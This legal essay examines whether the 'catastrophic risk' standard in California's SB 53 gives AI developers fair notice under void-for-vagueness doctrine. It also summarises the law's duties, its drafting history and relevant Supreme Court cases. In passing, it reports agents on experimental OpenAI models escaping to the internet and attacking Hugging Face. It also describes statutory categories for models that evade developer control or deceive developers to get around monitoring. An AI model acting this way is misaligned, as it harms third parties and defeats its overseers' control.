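# Legal vagueness in AI liability: fair notice to developers, room for regulators, and California's catastrophic risk standard

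## What California's SB 53 requires and where its risk standard applies

A law is vague when its words leave people unsure what they must do. In the United States, constitutional due process requires a law to give those it binds fair notice of what it forbids or requires, and a court may strike down a law too unclear to do so. Laws on advanced artificial intelligence raise this problem because some of their duties depend on how much risk a system carries, and nobody can yet measure that risk well. The main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois now have similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

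The central term in SB 53 is "catastrophic risk," which means roughly a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model "will materially contribute" to mass casualties or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not contain the phrase "materially likely," though the phrase is a useful shorthand for this kind of standard.

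### An ability nobody has tested

Suppose a company is two weeks from releasing a new language model. Its staff have tested whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon and written up the results. Then an engineer notices that the model, running as an agent (a program that takes actions on its own), can break into a practice network by combining small software flaws. Nobody has tested whether it could do the same to a hospital group or a payment system without human guidance, and a proper test would take longer than two weeks. Such an attack might cause billions of dollars in damage, or it might fail. The company's lawyers must decide whether the ability already amounts to a foreseeable and material risk. Their answer affects what the company reports to the state, what it can safely tell the public, and which employees the law protects if they complain to the Attorney General.

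The example is invented, but it resembles a real event. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major lab has identified. The state's account is an allegation, and it is easier to call an attack foreseeable after it happens than beforehand, when SB 53 requires developers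 to make that judgment.

### Whom the law covers and what they must do

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the law's duties fall on that group.

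These thresholds are rules in the legal sense, because they fix in advance what counts. A company can check them by adding up its computing operations and reading its own accounts. But rules this certain can fit the risks less closely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the computing threshold, although US government testing had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American models. The Legislature anticipated this problem. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise it every year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider how well people can tell, before they train or deploy a model, whether the law will apply to them.

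The statute thus makes fair notice a design goal, but only for determining who falls under the law. It does not require the department to review the definition of "catastrophic risk," and it gives no agency an express power to clarify the term by regulation.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

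Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

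Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, each penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so four missing quarterly summaries could be one violation or four. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must report incidents to the state and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no fine for violating either duty.

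The advocacy group ARI complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rest on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Members of the public cannot fill the gap by suing, because the act gives a private right of action only to whistleblowers, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Whistleblowers are in a fairly strong position. An employee has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that protected activity contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

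### The definition, part by part

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to a specified harm. The definition gives no probability for these terms, and commentators have paraphrased them loosely. Lawfare, for example, rendered "foreseeable and material risk" as "a foreseeable and physical danger", which is a different test.

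SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

All the harm must arise from a single incident. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cause $2 billion in losses but would not meet the threshold unless a court treated them as one event.

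The incident must also involve the model behaving in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

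The definition excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that a model outputs, if people could find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion adds little, because the definition's opening words already require a material contribution.

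Much of this helps the invented company. Its lawyers can see that the definition covers cyberattacks and sets the damage threshold at a billion dollars. They can also see that if a criminal gang steered the model at every step, the attack would fall outside the cyberattack category, whatever the damage. But the definition gives no figure for how probable such an attack has to be.

### Where the definition has legal effect

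SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk binds people only through the duties that use it. It appears in several places in the law, and its uncertainty matters more in some of them than in others.

The definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what a developer's frontier AI framework must cover. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", but it chooses the thresholds itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September 2025 hearing analysis, *SB 53*, that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with such risks. But a developer must follow the framework it publishes. If the invented company promised to test hacking ability before every release, then releasing the model untested breaks the law, whatever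 "material" means. SB 53 does not clearly require such a test if the company's framework never mentioned one.

The definition of catastrophic risk similarly affects the transparency reports and the summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. Both cover assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer has carried out, so the definition determines which internal studies it must summarise. A study that found the danger remote arguably still counts as an assessment. A developer has nothing to summarise about an ability that nobody studied, which gives it an awkward incentive to leave abilities unstudied.

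Incident reporting depends more heavily on the definition of catastrophic risk. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. The other two kinds of incident depend on the definition. One is harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The other is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A break-in at another company's servers, like the one at Hugging Face, injures nobody by itself, so whether a developer must report it depends on the risk standard, and the developer has 15 days to decide. A developer in doubt can report anyway with much less risk than if the report became public, because incident reports are exempt from California's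 public records law.

Developers can less easily rely on caution when they make public statements. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. If the invented company announced that its model posed no catastrophic risk, whether this was true would depend on whether the untested ability counted. The statute exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that investigated honestly and got it wrong therefore has a defence, though one that chose not to look would find it harder to argue that its statement was reasonable.

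The whistleblower chapter, which is in the Labor Code, repeats the definition of catastrophic risk but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", so it also covers risks from a frontier developer's smaller models. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclose reveals either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, but they don't have to be right about the risk.

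Business groups objected to the wording here. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called the terms "inherently subjective". They asked for a bright line because researchers working on something new may disagree about whether it is risky at all. They were right that researchers may disagree, but a company that cannot tell whether a complaint qualifies for protection can still comply by not punishing the person who made it.

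SB 53 also uses the term to limit local government. It overrides city and county rules adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Telling the state about a risk, and paying for the harm

SB 53 imposes duties of disclosure, so compliance depends on whether the company published, reported and told the truth. The act does not forbid a developer to create a catastrophic risk or to release a model that carries one, and it does not make a developer pay for harm. A liability case would instead decide whether the company's conduct caused a loss and whether it must compensate the people who suffered it.

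Suppose the invented company releases its model, an attack shuts down a chain of hospitals, and 60 patients die. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could seek penalties for an unreported incident, a misleading statement, a missing document or a failure to follow its own framework. If the company had committed none of these violations, SB 53 would offer no penalty. The families would have to rely on other law. The act's duties add to existing ones and do not limit existing remedies. The Legislature found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no operative section turns that finding into an enforceable duty. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

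*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as intended to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. On that view, a vague risk standard is tolerable because its main purpose is to draw out information. The act comes close to a prohibition in one place. A developer that promises in its framework not to release a model above some threshold must keep the promise, or publish a changed framework and explain why.

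When California sued OpenAI over allegedly dangerous conduct, it relied on older laws. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's theory that the company's disregard for safety created a public nuisance. Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, which would go well beyond a capped fine for a bad report.

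### How the text took shape

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was expanding SB 53 into a transparency measure, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), gives the definition of catastrophic risk as of that month. The casualty threshold was 100 people, and the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The harm also had to involve a "dangerous capability", which the bill defined separately with its own list.

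By September the drafters had lowered the threshold to 50, which widened the definition, but most of their other changes narrowed it. They removed the references to a scheme and a course of conduct. They also moved the list of dangerous capabilities into the definition and tightened it. The July list had included assisting in a cyberattack, as well as crimes that a model committed with "limited human intervention". The final text covers such crimes only if there was no meaningful human involvement.

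The July draft of SB 53 would have required a developer whose deployment "would pose a catastrophic risk" to publish its reasons for going ahead. The invented company would therefore have had to decide before release whether its deployment met that standard. The enacted law drops this duty and requires summaries of assessments and their results, which can report uncertainty.

The drafters also removed a provision in the July text that would have let the Attorney General redefine by regulation, from 2027, which developers the law covers. The September amendments instead left that decision with the Legislature and gave the Department of Technology its advisory role. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits due to start in 2030, and added the good-faith exception for statements. Lawmakers answered the bill's opponents largely by reducing the standard's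 legal consequences, and did not change its least certain words, "foreseeable and material risk" and "materially contribute".

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November to go further. They would have the state set baseline safety standards and give it authority to order an emergency shutdown. They would also cut the time for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations are not binding until the Legislature acts, and its members can introduce new bills from December 7, 2026.

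## What due process requires of a vague law

The Legislature put no figure on "foreseeable and material risk," so a developer facing a penalty under SB 53 could argue that the words are too unclear to enforce. The argument would rest on the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars a state from depriving a person of liberty or property without due process of law. The amendment protects companies too. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, courts can refuse to enforce a law if people cannot tell what it requires or if officials can enforce it as they please.

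### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The usual test of fair notice comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). Oklahoma required contractors on state projects to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality." A company building bridges near the town of Cleveland paid some of its labourers $3.20 a day, and the state's labor commissioner told it that the current rate was $3.60. But his own survey had found local employers paying from $3.00 to $4.05, and the statute did not specify whether the current rate was the lowest, the highest or the average. It was also unclear where the locality ended. Each day of underpayment was a separate offence, punishable by a fine of up to $500 or up to six months in prison. The Court held that a law violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning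 and differ as to its application."

The Court also explained why it had upheld other loosely worded laws. Some used technical terms that people in the trade understood. Others used words with a settled meaning in the common law (the law judges build up case by case), even though people might differ over matters of degree. In other cases, the text or the subject supplied "a standard of some sort." A developer challenging SB 53 would have to show that "foreseeable" and "material," both old legal words, supply no such standard when the subject is a frontier model.

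The Supreme Court explained the second ground in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over the treatment of its Black students. A court fined him $25 under an ordinance against wilfully making a noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Supreme Court wrote that a vague law leaves basic policy decisions to police officers, judges and juries, who decide case by case and by their own preferences. It upheld the ordinance, though it admitted that the question was close. The city had to show that the noise was incompatible with normal school activity, that it caused the disruption, and that the person made it on purpose. An officer can check whether a class has stopped. By contrast, a Cincinnati ordinance that the Court had struck down a year earlier punished groups on the sidewalk for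 conduct "annoying" to passers-by, which depends on who is passing.

In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court said that the vagueness doctrine's requirement that legislatures set minimal guidelines for enforcement is more important than its requirement of fair notice. California police had stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years under a law that required people wandering the streets to give "credible and reliable" identification on request. The state's lawyers told the Court that a jogger without papers might satisfy the law by reciting a name and address, or might have to answer questions about the route, depending on the officer. The Court struck down the law because it lacked minimal guidelines for enforcement, and in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999) it struck down an anti-loitering ordinance for the same reason.

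SB 53 is enforced in a very different setting. The Attorney General's lawyers can take months over a case, and they have to persuade a judge before any company pays a penalty. But they must still choose which unreported incidents to pursue, and the word "material" gives them little guidance.

*Kolender* also offers the state some support, because the Court said that due process does not demand impossible clarity. But the Court also observed that California could easily have written a more precise identification law. California could argue that nobody knows how to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a numerical threshold would look precise but settle little. A developer might answer that the Legislature could have named particular tests and results, much as it specified an exact number of computing operations.

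### Ambiguity, breadth and difficulty of proof

People often call a law vague when their complaint is something else, such as ambiguity. An ambiguous word has two or more definite meanings, and a court can cure the problem by picking one. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), the Supreme Court considered an Illinois village's rule requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs." The court below had worried that "designed" might refer to either the manufacturer's plan or the shopkeeper's intentions. The Supreme Court resolved the ambiguity by saying that any sensible business person would take it to mean the manufacturer's plan. SB 53's penalty clause has a similar ambiguity about how to count violations, which a court can settle by choosing one method. A court cannot settle how probable a cyberattack has to be in the same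 way, because probability is continuous and the statute sets no threshold.

Breadth is how much a law covers. The justices remarked that if a state court had read the village's ordinance to ban the sale of every pipe, a seller of corncob pipes could not have called it vague, because he would know that it applied to him. He would object to it for other reasons. Constitutional law uses "overbreadth" more narrowly, for a law that prohibits too much protected speech or conduct, however clearly it does so. Vagueness has a similar effect, because people who are unsure where a line falls tend to keep well away from it. But a law can become broader without becoming vaguer, as SB 53's definition did when its drafters lowered the casualty threshold.

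A violation can be hard to prove even when the law is clear. At Grayned's trial, both sides knew what the city had to prove, but they disagreed about what had happened. Government witnesses described hundreds of students crowding to the classroom windows, while defence witnesses said the only noise came from police loudspeakers.

The company imagined earlier, whose model has untested hacking ability, faces both problems. Whether the model could break into a hospital group without human guidance is a hard factual question, though a long enough test might answer it. Suppose the test put the chance of a billion-dollar attack in the model's first year at one in a thousand. The company's lawyers still would not know whether that was a "material" risk. This uncertainty about the legal standard raises the due process problem, and better testing would not remove it.

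### Estimating a matter of degree

A law may still require people to make estimates and punish them for estimating wrongly. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court heard the case of turpentine company executives convicted of conspiring to restrain trade. The Court had recently read the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, to prohibit only undue restraints. The executives argued that an honest businessman could now go to prison because a less competent jury later disagreed with him about which restraints were undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that this could happen but found it constitutional. He wrote that the law is full of cases where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. A fatal act may be murder, manslaughter or an accident depending on how dangerous it was by common experience, and someone who drives furiously into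 a crowd may be guilty of murder however little he expected a death. The Court reversed the executives' convictions, but only because the trial judge had misdirected the jury.

A year later Holmes wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *International Harvester Company v. Kentucky* (1914), and this time the Court struck the law down. Kentucky's courts had read the state's antitrust laws to let companies combine to control prices, so long as the price did not depart from the product's "real value," which they defined as its market value under fair competition and normal conditions. International Harvester, a combination of farm machinery makers, had raised its prices by 10 to 15 percent since 1902. It showed that the cost of materials had risen by 20 to 25 percent and the cost of labour by 27.5 percent. The state said this was no defence, because the combination had saved the company more than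 those increases cost it. To know whether it was breaking the law, the company had to work out what its harvesters would have sold for if it had never been formed and nothing else had disturbed the market for nine years.

Holmes insisted that the two decisions were consistent. The Sherman Act required people to judge actual conditions, and they could draw on many civil precedents and on familiar business practice to stay within the law. Kentucky required them to guess at a price in "an imaginary world." Holmes said the problem went beyond the ordinary uncertainty of a jury trial, because the facts needed for an answer did not exist and even the sharpest commercial mind could not have supplied them.

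The federal food law in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Company* (1921) made it a crime to wilfully charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, with up to two years in prison. Prosecutors used it against a St. Louis grocer who had sold a 100-pound bag of sugar for $19.50. The law did not say whether to judge a price by the grocer's costs, his profit, his competitors' prices or his customers' poverty. The Supreme Court said that the law "forbids no specific or definite act" and compared it to a statute punishing anything a jury thought harmful to the public. Trial judges who had tried conscientiously to apply it had reached conflicting results.

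Whether a broad word is vague depends partly on what the people who must obey it already know and do. In a companion case, the Supreme Court's *Weeds v. United States* (1921), a separate opinion argued that a ban on conspiring to charge "excessive prices" was clear enough because merchants already compared prices with fair market value every day. On that view, the food law had a standard, though Congress had not spelled it out.

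SB 53, like the Sherman Act, applies to concrete facts, in this case a particular model and what it can do. It also leaves far less open than the food law did, since it lists the kinds of model behaviour that count and fixes the amount of harm. Its weak point is that developers have little experience to guide them. Holmes relied on business conditions that he called "as permanent as anything human" and on a long record of earlier cases, and the reckless driver in his example could rely on what everyone knows about cars and crowds. Developers replace frontier models within months, and they have no comparable record of decisions about how much catastrophic risk is material.

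### What makes courts stricter or more lenient

Courts require more clarity from some laws than from others. *Hoffman Estates* lists the factors that determine how much a law needs. The case involved Flipside, a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers alongside magazines such as *High Times*. The owner asked the village attorney which items needed a licence under a village ordinance. The attorney advised clearing out one section of the store. The owner did so, but then sued before the village had tried to enforce the ordinance.

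Courts apply a more lenient vagueness test to economic regulation because its subject is usually narrower and because businesses, which have to plan carefully, can be expected to read the law before they act. SB 53 fits this description well, since its penalties apply only to large developers, which can afford good lawyers.

SB 53 has only civil penalties. This also favours the state in a vagueness challenge, because an unclear law has less severe consequences when nobody can go to prison for breaking it.

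A scienter requirement (that the violator knew, or had reason to know, certain facts) can make up for some vagueness because it protects people who break a law unknowingly. The words "marketed for use" did this in the village's ordinance, since a shopkeeper can hardly market a pipe for smoking cannabis unintentionally. SB 53 provides some of this protection. It excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and the deadline for reporting an incident runs only from its discovery, but the act does not say that the developer must know the incident meets the legal definition. Scienter cannot cure every vague law, however. The Supreme Court struck down the food law in *L. Cohen Grocery* even though it punished only those who acted "willfully." A grocer could know every fact about a sale of sugar and still have no idea what makes a price unjust.

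A business may also be able to ask an agency what the law means before acting. The village had a procedure for requesting an interpretive rule, though nobody had used it. The Court added that regulations will often be enough to clarify an uncertain economic standard. SB 53 provides neither a procedure for requesting an interpretation of its definition of catastrophic risk nor regulations to clarify it.

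The Court in *Hoffman Estates* said that perhaps the most important factor is whether a law threatens to inhibit constitutional rights such as free speech. If it does, the test is stricter. SB 53 requires companies to publish documents and penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer has some basis for asking for the stricter test. The trade group NetChoice has asked for it against other California technology laws in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The state could reply that the act regulates what companies tell the public about their own products. The village of Hoffman Estates won a similar argument, but its ordinance regulated how a shop displayed its goods and did not require the owner to write anything.

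The village conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal," so the Court was prepared to apply a fairly strict test, but it still upheld the ordinance. The licensing guidelines named roach clips (holders for the end of a marijuana cigarette), and the shop admitted selling them. The village's own attorney, president and police chief had seemed confused about which other items the ordinance covered, and they relied heavily on the judgment of police officers. The Court took the risk of arbitrary enforcement seriously but would not strike down the ordinance over it before anyone had enforced it. It said the main question for a business regulation is whether it gives fair warning of what it prohibits.

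That is hard to reconcile with *Kolender*, decided the following year, which ranked limits on enforcement above fair notice. The justices in *Kolender* noted that the law in the earlier case regulated shopkeeping, while the one before them let police arrest people on the street. SB 53 is much more like the shopkeeping law, so a developer would probably do better to argue that it had no fair notice than that the Attorney General has too much discretion.

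Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* criticizes these factors as "blunt categorizations," and SB 53 supports that criticism. The law is an economic regulation, which calls for a lenient vagueness test, but it also governs what companies say, which may call for a stricter one. *Hoffman Estates* gives no method for weighing these factors against each other, beyond remarking that constitutional rights may matter most.

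### Whether civil penalties deserve a lighter test

The most serious challenge to the lenient treatment of civil laws came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident with two burglary convictions in California, for committing a "crime of violence." It argued for a less strict vagueness test because deportation is a civil matter, but five justices found part of the term's definition too vague. Four of the five, SCOTUSblog reported, said deportation is grave enough to require the strictest test. They left the less strict test in place for less drastic civil penalties.

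Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the fifth vote but did not join that part of the opinion. He argued that if severity matters, courts should not ignore the many civil laws whose penalties are far harsher than those of many crimes (quoted in the Cato Institute's *Vague laws invite arbitrary power*). His examples included indefinite civil commitment, the confiscation of a home and the loss of a business licence on which a family depends (quoted in Johnson, *Crime Based Removal Provision is Unconstitutionally Vague*, 2020). He saw no reason for Congress to write deportation laws more clearly than laws that impose these penalties.

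In his *Dimaya* opinion, Gorsuch also appealed to history, citing an English case about a statute that made it a felony to steal "sheep, or other cattle." "Cattle" then covered many more animals than it does now, including some wild ones, and the court disregarded the word. He added that early American courts refused to apply vague criminal laws even when the penalties were modest. He also argued that a vague statute lets a legislature pass hard questions to a few judges and prosecutors instead of settling them in public debate, as it is supposed to do.

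There are also good arguments for holding civil laws to a looser standard than criminal ones. A civil penalty usually takes money rather than liberty, and a company can treat some legal uncertainty as a cost of doing business. Many useful civil laws are also broadly worded. California's unfair competition law, which the state is using against OpenAI, prohibits "unfair" business practices without listing them. If every such law had to meet the standard for a criminal statute, legislatures would need to foresee each abuse in detail, and companies would have good reason to look for gaps. Gorsuch could answer that long use has given many of these broad words a settled meaning, which *Connally* allows, but that answer works better for "unfair" than for a catastrophic risk standard that took effect in 2026.

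No other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion, so *Hoffman Estates* still supplies the framework. His two main arguments, about the severity of the penalty and about who makes the law, would apply differently to SB 53. The act's maximum penalty of $1 million is 2,000 times the largest fine in either *Connally* or *Hoffman Estates*, but it is a small fraction of a large developer's revenue, and the company keeps its right to operate. Unless a court counted violations very generously, the penalty would not be comparable to losing a home. The argument about who makes the law applies however small the fine. It would count against SB 53 if "material" leaves the Attorney General and a judge, rather than the Legislature, to decide how much risk of catastrophe a developer must report.

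### Attacking the whole law or one use of it

A developer could challenge a law as vague in two ways. It could bring a facial challenge to the law as written, and if it won, the state could no longer enforce the provision against anyone. Or it could bring an as-applied challenge, arguing that the law gave it no fair notice in its particular circumstances. If that challenge succeeded, the law would stay in force for everyone else.

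Facial challenges to business regulations are hard to win. Under *Hoffman Estates*, if a law does not reach constitutionally protected conduct, the challenger must show that it is vague in all of its applications. The court looks first at what the challenger did, and a party whose conduct the law plainly covers cannot argue that it is unclear as applied to others. Flipside, the challenger in that case, sold roach clips, which the ordinance plainly covered. It therefore could not win by asking whether the ordinance also covered a paper clip displayed next to *Rolling Stone*, a question that had troubled the lower court. The justices distinguished an imprecise but understandable standard from no standard at all.

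The rule has weakened somewhat since then. In *Kolender*, over Justice Byron White's dissent, the Court said that criminal laws must be clearer than civil ones and that it had sometimes struck down criminal laws on their face even though they had some valid uses. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a criminal sentencing case, the Court rejected the idea that a vague provision is constitutional merely because some conduct clearly falls within it. It is uncertain how much these decisions help a company challenging a civil regulation.

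SB 53 would probably survive a facial challenge based on vagueness alone. Several of its duties, such as publishing a model's release date, do not depend on the risk standard, and the standard clearly covers some cases. If a company's tests showed that its model could reliably guide a beginner through making and releasing a nerve agent, and the company planned to release the model with no safeguards, few people would doubt that the risk was foreseeable and material. A court that saw a serious threat to speech would be less tolerant of the unclear cases.

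An as-applied challenge better suits the company with the untested hacking ability. It could wait until the Attorney General sought a penalty, perhaps for failing to report an incident, and then argue that neither the statute nor other developers' practice had given it notice that the incident was reportable. By then the judge would have actual facts to consider. The company could also show how the state had treated its competitors, evidence Flipside could not have had because it sued before any enforcement. The drawback is that a company has to risk breaking the law to find out what it means.

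Judges may prefer to rule on a narrow ground. Justices Holmes and Brandeis agreed with the result in *Connally* only because the company had not violated the wage law by any measure available near Cleveland. They saw no need to decide whether the law was void for everyone.

### How courts can narrow a law to save it

Before striking down a state law, a court must consider whether a narrower reading would make it clear enough. Under *Grayned*, federal courts have no power to narrow a state law. They follow the state courts' reading, and if the state courts have not interpreted the law, they try to infer its meaning from the text and from rulings on similar laws. A state appeals court's reading can be enough. In *Kolender*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a California appeals court's reading that had stood for nine years and that the California Supreme Court had declined to review. A California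 appeals court ruling on SB 53 could therefore shape a later federal case.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance in *Grayned* by reading it narrowly. The justices said that the phrase "tends to disturb" might have troubled them by itself. But the Illinois Supreme Court had read similar words in a Chicago ordinance to require an imminent threat of violence, and the justices concluded that the Illinois court would limit Rockford's ordinance to actual or imminent disruption of the school.

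Other attempts to define vague terms failed. An Oklahoma court had explained that "locality" in the wage law meant "neighborhood" or "vicinity," which the Court in *Connally* said offered only "a choice of uncertainties." Kentucky's definition of "real value" required companies to guess the price in an imaginary market. The California appeals court whose definition was at issue in *Kolender* had said that credible identification meant identification "carrying reasonable assurance" that it was authentic, which left each officer to decide how much assurance was reasonable. All three definitions replaced one vague phrase with another. The Illinois reading worked because it gave people something they could observe.

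A California court that read "material risk" to mean "substantial risk" or "significant risk" would repeat Oklahoma's mistake. It could make the term clearer by tying it to evidence, such as by holding that a risk is material once the developer's own tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold in its published framework. Developers would then know when a risk counts as material, but each would set its own threshold, and a company that ran few tests would benefit. The court could not simply announce that a risk becomes material at one percent, because nothing in the statute supports choosing that figure over many others, and the Supreme Court refused to make such a choice among wage rates in *Connally*.

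The enforcing agency's interpretation also counts, though *Grayned* gave it less weight than a court's. Rockford helped its case by telling the justices that it was concerned only with actual disruption of the school. In *Kolender*, California's lawyers weakened theirs by saying that a suspect broke the law unless the officer was satisfied. If the Attorney General's office ever has to defend SB 53's risk standard, the judge is likely to ask what a developer could have done to meet it, and the state will need a more definite answer than whatever satisfies the enforcing official.

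## The catastrophic risk definition, word by word

California's most natural reply to a vagueness challenge is that the Legislature used established legal terms. In *Connally*, the Supreme Court distinguished vague laws from those whose terms had a settled meaning in the common law, and "foreseeable," "material" and "contribute" have long been used in other areas of law. But judges worked out those meanings in cases about car accidents, mergers and asbestos, and a developer needs to know how they apply to a kind of disaster with hardly any history.

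### Foreseeable

In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken it into account, even if it was not probable. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph* (1983), a drunk driver hit a telephone booth with a man inside, who said he saw the car coming but could not get the door open. The California Supreme Court let his case against the companies responsible for the booth go to a jury. The companies needed to foresee only the general kind of harm, a car hitting someone in a roadside booth, not exactly how it would happen.

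California judges have used the word in a similar way in criminal cases. State law punishes a caretaker who willfully puts a child in circumstances "likely to produce great bodily harm or death." The California Supreme Court's *People v. Superior Court (Ghilotti)* (2002) cites an appeals court that found such circumstances where the danger was "reasonably foreseeable," as when an adult keeps a loaded gun where children can reach it. That finding did not require anyone to calculate the odds that a child would pick up the gun.

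Much of this applies to SB 53. Its definition lists the kinds of model behaviour that count, so a developer can hardly argue that nobody could have imagined a model helping with a nerve agent or attacking a computer network. For those harms, "foreseeable" excludes only far-fetched ways they could come about.

"Foreseeable" is harder to apply to a particular model. A telephone company can see the traffic on a road, but a developer learns what its model can do mainly by testing it, so a developer that tests less can foresee less. Tort law deals with this by holding a company to what a reasonable company would have found out. A court could apply the same standard under SB 53, but it would have to decide which tests a reasonable developer runs, and the act does not list any.

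### Material

The best-known legal meaning of "material" comes from securities law, where it describes facts that a company must not misstate or omit. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC from its founder's family and put five nominees on TSC's board. The board then proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National. A shareholder complained that the document asking investors to approve the sale omitted facts about National's control and about how favourable the terms were.

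The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information." It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote.

That test is easiest to apply when the effect of a fact is certain. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court had to apply it to a merger that might never have happened. Basic had been discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering since 1976, but publicly denied it three times before its board accepted an offer in December 1978. Investors who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks became material only once the two sides had agreed on price and structure.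 The justices accepted that such a bright line is easier to follow, but said this did not justify ignoring the purpose of the securities laws.

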